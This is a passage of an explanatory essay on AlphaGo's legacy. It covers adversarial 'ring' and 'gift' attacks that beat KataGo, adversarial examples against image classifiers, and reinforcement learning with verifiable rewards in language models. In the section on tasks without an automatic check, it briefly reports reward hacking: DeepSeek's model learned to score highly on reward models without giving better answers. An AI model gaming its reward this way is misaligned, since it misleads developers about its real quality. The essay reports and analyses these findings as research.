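In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings, and he later increased the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo with 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new KataGo, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move.

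Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In the second, they alternately trained an adversary and a defender for nine rounds, so that the defender faced many kinds of ring. In the third, they trained a new Go program that used a transformer instead of convolution, because Wu had suggested that convolution might cause the problem. They then trained a new or improved adversary against each defended program.

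| Defended program | Attack | Simulations per move | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring | 4,096 | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

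In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to take one back. The rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

After nine rounds, the defender could beat every earlier adversary, but the last one still won often, with about a quarter as much computation as the defender. A separately trained adversary, with less than 5% of the computation, won 81% of games at 512 simulations. It won only 4% at 4,096 simulations, so the extra training did make the program harder to beat. The training also seems to have reduced the program's strength somewhat, since the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the defender when both used 4,096 simulations.

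The rings in these attacks differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. People find these differences subtle and can deal with one ring about as easily as another. KataGo had learned to handle the rings it trained on, but this skill carried over poorly to the others.

The transformer result makes convolution an unlikely explanation. *Adversarial Policies in Go*, the researchers' website, rates the transformer program just short of superhuman at 32,768 simulations per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. But it was still vulnerable to rings, and it lost 2.5% of its games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, a commenter who had blamed convolution accepted that this was wrong, and thought the newer attacks probably worked because the collapse was too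 many moves ahead for the network to detect.

Ju and colleagues got a better result from a network that mixes convolution with transformer blocks. The adversary won 23.9% of 720 games started from 24 openings that already contained a ring, compared with 70.4% against a purely convolutional network. But they did not retrain the adversary against the mixed network, and the other experiments suggest that a fixed attack is much easier to resist than one that adapts.

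Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spot, so neither side learns to build rings or punish them. They suggest training against a varied group of opponents instead. The newest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024, and later networks may be more resistant.

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports similar results in the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Programs that were closely matched against each other scored 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. That figure comes from a single training run against each program, but it is another sign that playing strength is a poor guide to how well a program resists attack.

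### How image classifiers go wrong

In his column on AlphaGo, Nielsen gave an example of how poorly people understood neural networks. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues had taken a network that was extremely good at recognising images and made it misclassify them by changing the pixels so slightly that people saw no difference. Researchers call such images adversarial examples. To find one, they look for the smallest change $r$ to a photograph $x$ that makes the classifier $f$ give a chosen wrong label $\ell$:

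$$\text{minimise } \lVert r\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=\ell$$

A common explanation is that many tiny changes add up. Take an invented unit that reads a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and gives each number a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker raises each number by 0.01 where the weight is positive and lowers it by 0.01 where the weight is negative. Nobody would notice this, but the unit's output rises by

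$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 15$$

If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most of the effects would cancel out, and the output would typically move by only about 0.04. So a network can tolerate ordinary noise well and still fail when an attacker calculates the noise from the network itself.

Classifiers also made errors on images that nobody had designed to exploit a particular network. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues at the University of Tübingen combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96% of the time, compared with about 22% for a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Texture is usually a good clue in photographs, so a network can score well by relying on it. This weakness has shrunk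 with larger models and more data. By 2023 a very large vision transformer from Google chose the shape 87% of the time.

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues at Berkeley collected new test photographs by repeating ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. The classifiers' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The new photographs seem to have been slightly harder, and that was enough to cause the large drop. Tuning to the old test does not fully explain it, since the networks that had done best on that test generally did best on the new one too.

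Deliberate attacks have been harder to overcome. In a 2024 review, Tseng and colleagues still listed image classifiers among the systems that fail badly on adversarial inputs. Several studies had found vision transformers modestly more resistant than convolutional networks, but others disputed this.

### How similar the failures are

To make an adversarial photograph, an attacker must control the pixels and alter them in a way that no camera would produce. A ring of stones on a Go board is rare but legal, and KataGo itself places the stones that form it. In this respect the Go failure is closer to classifiers' errors on new photographs, which are genuine but differ from the training data. But the adversary also resembles an attack on a classifier, because it searches for a particular network's mistakes. One adversary that did well against late versions of KataGo did not transfer well to an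 early version.

People very rarely make the ring error, and Tseng and colleagues report that an amateur can defend against their attacks almost every time. The difference between people and programs is less certain for images. Researchers generally suspect that tiny changes to a photograph hardly affect people, but a 2023 study found that such changes can influence human perception too. A person can also learn the ring strategy and use it against other programs, whereas nobody could learn to adjust 150,000 pixel values by hand.

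More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but ordinary image classifiers don't search, so they can't be strengthened this way. In both fields, training a network on known attacks protects it fairly well against those attacks, but new ones often get through.

### Shallow patterns or ordinary weak spots

One reading of these failures is that the networks have learned shallow patterns that match the right concept in common cases but not in others. KataGo's errors with rings support this reading. Whether a group can survive is a basic question in Go, yet KataGo's assessment can change completely when someone breaks a ring without affecting the group's safety. More than a year of training on rings did not give it a rule that covered them all.

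The other reading is that every learner, including people, has weak spots that a dedicated opponent will find. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play, which beats people or strong programs, from perfect play, which requires an optimal move in every legal position, so a superhuman program can still make serious errors. The contest was also unequal, because the adversary trained against a frozen program that could not learn from defeat, and it could look up the program's likely replies. Nobody has ever trained against a human champion under those conditions, and an opponent who did might find some absurd way to beat Lee. People also have stable errors of perception, such as optical illusions that persist after someone has explained them.

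Tseng and colleagues propose a test that takes some of this into account. They ask whether a person with ordinary skill would consistently get a much better result than the program if they took over at moments chosen by an all-knowing observer. If so, the program has a weakness that people don't share. KataGo fails this test, because an amateur could take over and save the ring. The second reading explains why a program this strong has weaknesses, but not why this weakness is so elementary. Pelrine's wins also show that a person can exploit the weakness without millions of games or access to the network.

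A commenter on the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo has almost the right concepts, with one or two bugs that more training could remove, or so many errors that a new exploit would appear for every one developers fix. These are the mild and severe versions of the first reading, and the later experiments fall between them. Most of the successful attacks used rings, which suggests one large gap in what KataGo had learned. But training closed only parts of that gap, and the gift attack exploited a different error.

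None of these experiments used AlphaGo. The closest was by Timbers and colleagues, who attacked a faithful copy of AlphaZero. They won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it ran 800 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues' estimates of the copy's strength range from slightly better than Lee to well below the world's best.

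## What carried over from games to open-ended tasks

AlphaGo's direct successors worked on tasks with exact scores. People now mostly use large language models for open-ended tasks, and the developers of these models adopted only part of AlphaGo's method.

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. At this stage it is mostly imitating people, as AlphaGo did in the first stage of its training. Many developers then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems, a computer checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This resembles AlphaGo's second stage, self-play.

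### Training on answers a computer can check

The Chinese company DeepSeek described this kind of training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with a model of 671 billion weights, already trained on text, and gave the model problems in mathematics, programming and logic. For each problem, the model wrote 16 responses, each with its reasoning followed by an answer. Simple rule-based checks compared the final answer with the correct one or ran the model's code on test cases. The reward also depended on the layout of the response, but not on the quality of the reasoning.

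Each answer's reward $r_i$ is compared with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an $A$ of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers it in the wrong ones, in proportion to $A$. AlphaGo's policy network learned in much the same way on its second run, when the developers subtracted the predicted result from the actual one. If all 16 answers are wrong, every $A$ is zero and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

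On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average competitor's. Its responses also grew much longer. It began to check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the model did not start from random weights. Even a badly played game of Go has a winner, but a random language model would produce meaningless tokens and have practically no correct answers to learn from. The results also depended heavily on which model DeepSeek started with. It first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights and got no meaningful improvement on the AIME. Larger models did improve, as did a 7-billion-weight model that already specialised in mathematics.

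### Credit for a move and credit for an answer

Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who has rebuilt AlphaGo with modern tools, compared AlphaGo Zero's training with that of language models in a 2026 interview, Dwarkesh's *Eric Jang*. In AlphaGo Zero, the search finds a better move than the network's own choice at nearly every turn, so every position supplies a training target. Reinforcement learning for language models usually treats a whole answer as one action, so all of its tokens, of which there may be 100,000 in a long answer, get the same credit.

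Jang illustrated the inefficiency with two equally strong Go programs that play 100 games of 300 moves. One wins 51 games because it happens to find a single better move in one of them. If training imitates the winner, only one move in about 30,000 is worth learning, and the rest add noise. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, recalled that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had described this kind of training as "sucking supervision through a straw".

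The original AlphaGo's policy training had the same weakness, and language-model developers compensate as DeepMind did, by using a very large number of attempts. By my calculation from DeepSeek's settings, its model learned from about 5.3 million answers, while AlphaGo's policy network learned from 1.28 million games. So this part of language-model training is closer to the AlphaGo of 2016 than to AlphaGo Zero.

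### Why tree search did not carry over

DeepSeek did try AlphaGo's other main component, Monte Carlo tree search. It split answers into steps, used the search with a value model to look for good sequences of steps, and trained both the language model and the value model on the results. *DeepSeek-R1* lists this among its unsuccessful attempts and gives two reasons. A text has vastly more possible continuations than a Go position, and when the team limited how many the search could explore from each point, the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The team also struggled to train a value model that could judge a half-finished argument. Search could improve answers when it had a good value model, but the team couldn't get the repeated improvement that AlphaGo Zero got from training on its own searches. DeepSeek added that its failure did not prove the approach unworkable.

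Jang pointed out that AlphaGo's search relies on visit counts, but in language a program will probably never sample the same sentence twice, so nearly every count is zero or one. He also suspected that such a search would favour correct but obvious thoughts. He thought it might still return in some form, and that it suits mathematics better than business negotiation.

Cost is another obstacle. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes an MCTS run on one mathematics problem that used up to 20 million tokens, or about $100. The run was expensive because the program evaluated each step by completing the solution many times, as Go programs did with rollouts before AlphaGo's value network.

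Researchers are still trying to use tree search. *DeepSearch* (2025) puts it back into training and defines a "move" as a stretch of 256 tokens, with at most about 64 moves in a solution. The rules of Go define what a move is, but *DeepSearch* had to find this length by experiment, because longer stretches made correct solutions harder to find.

Language models do something like search within their own text, although no separate program builds a tree. They try an approach, detect that it fails and go back. Jang agreed that this can look like human reasoning.

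### New abilities or more reliable ones

AlphaGo Zero owed its skill to reinforcement learning, since its network knew nothing beforehand. With a language model, the same kind of training might only bring out what the model had already learned from text. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

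$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

In an invented example with two problems, the original model solves each 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, though, the original model almost certainly solves both and the trained model only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when given one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that the original models could already produce the reasoning the trained models used, and contrasted this with Go, where reinforcement learning had produced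 new strategies.

Whether a solution is "within reach", however, depends on how many attempts are allowed. AlphaGo Zero's random network could also have produced a brilliant game by luck, given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledged that even random tokens would solve any problem in an astronomical number of attempts, but argued that the original models needed only 128 or 1,024.

One reply is that some of those successes were lucky, since a model can reason badly and still reach the right answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if the reasoning was also correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-weight model beat the original model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Another language model judged the reasoning, with some manual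 checks. Yue and colleagues had inspected reasoning by hand for only about thirty hard problems, and found valid solutions to nearly all of them.

Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that correct reasoning leads to a right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that faulty reasoning does. With $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the average credit for an attempt with correct reasoning is

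$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

This is positive whenever $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$. With $p_c = 0.3$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, it is about 1.0, compared with −0.43 for faulty reasoning. Training therefore favours sound reasoning on average, although it rewards individual lucky guesses. But the argument applies only if the model already reasons correctly some of the time, so it doesn't show that training creates reasoning the model never had.

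*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the training schedule explains much of the decline that Yue and colleagues measured. The researchers gave a model eight attempts at each training problem. If the model succeeds even once, its estimated chance of success is at least 1 in 8, so it would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. More practice on that problem can't extend the range of problems the model solves, but it does make the model settle on fewer ways of solving them. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, the score on one attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the score on 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

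When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, it outperformed the original on hard tests, even when each had 256 attempts. The model could learn from these failures because each one earned a reward of −1. Ordinary training also led to solutions for some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, although more problems went from solved to unsolved. This is good evidence that training can expand the range of problems a model can solve, but the original model may have been able to solve some of the new ones on rare occasions. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time.

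Studies of the models' internals also report different effects of training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed a model's outputs without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally. These findings are compatible, since a model could acquire a few new features and still represent arithmetic errors much as before.

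The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) attributes many of the conflicting results to how well the model suited the task before training. It cites a project in which longer training extended what a model could solve in some difficult programming tasks but levelled off in others. This training seems mostly to make existing abilities far more reliable and sometimes to add to them. That is less than it did for AlphaGo Zero, but a model that solves a problem nine times in ten is much more useful than one that solves it once in fifty.

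### Whether playing games improves other reasoning

Two studies from 2025 tested directly for the kind of transfer Brundage had in mind by training language models on simple games and then testing them on mathematics.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had a model play both sides of three games: noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker called Kuhn poker, and a negotiation game. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move and learned only from wins and losses. The researchers then tested it on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science. As a control, they trained copies of the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

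| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play beat imitation in every row of the table, and it also worked better than training against a fixed opponent. When the model trained against one of Google's smaller models, its win rate against that opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than it did with self-play. Liu and colleagues think the model had learned to exploit patterns in that opponent's play.

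The models in the first three rows, which had learned from text but had no later training in following instructions, gained much more than the last two. Those two had been trained to follow instructions or to reason, and gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the first model's score to 43.4%, which was nearly the whole improvement, and the game has only three cards, so it can't teach much mathematics. The most likely explanation is that playing taught the models to work through a problem before answering, which the last two already did.

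Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, trained a model with 7 billion weights that accepts images and text on two games. It steered a snake towards apples while avoiding a rival snake in one, and judged whether an object had turned by 90° or 180° in the other. Training on both games raised its average score on three sets of mathematics questions with pictures from 47.7% to 50.6%, slightly above the 50.1% of a similar model trained on mathematics itself. The controls used only the snake game.

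| Training | Mathematics | Geometry | Arithmetic with pictured blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 44.8% | 54.9% |
| Snake | 49.4% | 55.0% | 82.6% |
| Snake, without reasoning hints | 48.0% | 50.1% | 80.4% |
| Snake, with random moves as the right answers | 47.5% | 47.5% | 55.4% |
| Imitation of correct Snake moves | 38.0% | 32.1% | 71.5% |

The random-move control is important because some earlier models had improved at mathematics even when trained on random rewards. Training on random moves brought almost no gain, so something about playing well transferred. The game training helped most with pictured blocks and geometry, which, like Snake, involve positions in space.

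The result for mathematics is weaker. The training prompts contained hints written by another language model, such as advice to calculate the distance to each apple. Without the hints, the gain in mathematics shrank from 1.7 points to 0.3, so part of what transferred from the game was probably practice in following mathematical advice.

### Unfamiliar games

Xie and colleagues tried their model, after the same training, on seven Atari games it had not trained on. Its total score rose from 1,253 to 2,251, but 700 of the extra points came from Ms. Pac-Man. It did no better at Pong and did worse at Breakout.

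Liu and colleagues also tested their model on new games against another language model. It won 31.6% of its games of Snake, up from 7.8% before training, and 99.8% of its games of Pig Dice, up from 0.2%. But a version of the same model with ordinary instruction training and no self-play won 25.2% at Snake and 97.6% at Pig Dice, so most of the improvement did not require practice at games.

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a harder test called ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.37% for the best AI system at release, which an April revision raised to 0.50%. On 24 July the foundation reported 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On 3 September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra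 on ARC-AGI-3*, it reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's newest model.

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that shows a model the game, records what has happened and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model, so 62.7% is the score to compare with earlier ones. The 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game. That score measures the model together with those features, so the gap between the two scores is not progress over time. The foundation said it was not claiming that the model is AGI.

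AlphaGo's descendants never approached even the lower score, because each had to train on a game before playing it. The games still have a definite end and an automatic score, so the result is strong evidence about handling unfamiliar rules but weaker evidence about tasks where nobody can say exactly what counts as success.

Another approach brings back the search method AlphaGo used, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the written rules of a game and some recorded play. The model wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves, works out the next position and recognises the end of the game. MCTS then used that program to plan moves. The study tested 10 games, including four invented for it. In nine of the 10, planning with MCTS did at least as well as having Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro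 choose moves directly.

Having a language model write a game's rules as code avoids the difficulties DeepSeek had with search, because the search runs over moves in the game instead of sentences. MuZero needed a great deal of play to learn its model of a game, whereas the language model could write one from a description. But the method only works where someone can describe the rules well enough to turn them into code.

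### The prediction about programming

The next sign Yudkowsky named in 2016 was a sudden jump in machine programming, to things people had thought impossibly hard for AI. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, has published a series of results that can help test this. For each model, it estimates how long a task can be, in the time a skilled person would need, for the model to complete it half the time. Most of the tasks are in software.

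| Model | Date | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered some recent values by up to 20%. Even so, AI systems now have the abilities Yudkowsky described. In 2016, few people would have expected a program to do half a day of a software engineer's work from a written request.

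Progress on open-ended tasks looks more like a trend getting steeper than a jump at one point. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the length of task that models could complete doubled about 5.9 times in 29 months. At METR's 2019 to 2025 rate of one doubling every seven months, this would have taken about 41 months, so GPT-5 was roughly a year ahead of the trend. That is less than AlphaGo's lead of a few years, and it built up over several models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* puts the doubling time since 2024 at only 89 days.

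The change can look more sudden from inside a company. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is Anthropic's own count, and it depends on when engineers chose to hand work over to Claude as well as on what the model could do.

AlphaGo's approach carried over only partly to programming. Programming suits verifiable rewards because a computer can run the code and check whether it passes its tests, and DeepSeek trained its model this way. But the models had already learned from huge amounts of human-written code, and they did not need AlphaGo's tree search or an opponent. Yudkowsky was right that programming would be important to watch, but progress there is not good evidence for sudden jumps.

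### Tasks without an automatic check

DeepSeek could not train its model to write well with the method it had used to teach it to solve equations. The version trained only on rule-based scoring performed poorly at writing and general questions, and it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For the finished model, DeepSeek added worked examples and reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers is better. It trained one on 66,000 pairs of answers that another language model had compared.

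Reward models are a weak substitute for a game result. A language model can learn to produce answers that score highly without being better, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek found this happened when it trained against its reward models for too long, so it used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. AlphaGo's value network could also be wrong, but the results of finished games corrected it.

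*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes verifiable rewards as "fundamentally constrained" to tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming, and tries to teach reasoning from examples of good answers instead. Training with verifiable rewards might still help somewhat with other tasks, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that the resulting reasoning helps much less with general questions than with problems that a computer can check.

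David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, are more hopeful. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that useful human data is running out and that systems trained on it can't go far beyond what people already know. They expect future systems to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, over months or years. The reward would come from measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate and sleep for a health assistant, and the user's feedback would help determine which measurements count. They accept that AlphaGo's generation of systems never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones.

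Yue and colleagues partly agree with Silver and Sutton. They doubt that present training adds much, but they recommend improving it with longer training and more interaction with an environment. Karpathy's objection about supervision through a straw is harder to answer. AlphaGo made up for poor credit assignment with millions of attempts, but a health assistant that gets one useful result a month can't. Measurements can also be hacked like any other reward. For example, a person may sleep longer because they are ill. Silver and Sutton rely on user feedback to correct such mistakes, but that puts human judgment back into the reward, and people are slow and can be misled.

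Research is a useful test because it includes both tasks with a measurable score and open-ended ones. When Jang rebuilt AlphaGo, he had language models run much of the project in an automatic loop. They were good at writing and running experiments and at tuning settings, all of which produce a number to improve, but they struggled to choose the next question and to recognise a dead end.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports a similar division. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions behind two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers rejected the agents' research in both cases. Two cases are too few to say how often this would happen, and the researchers may have been strict about questions they had spent months on.
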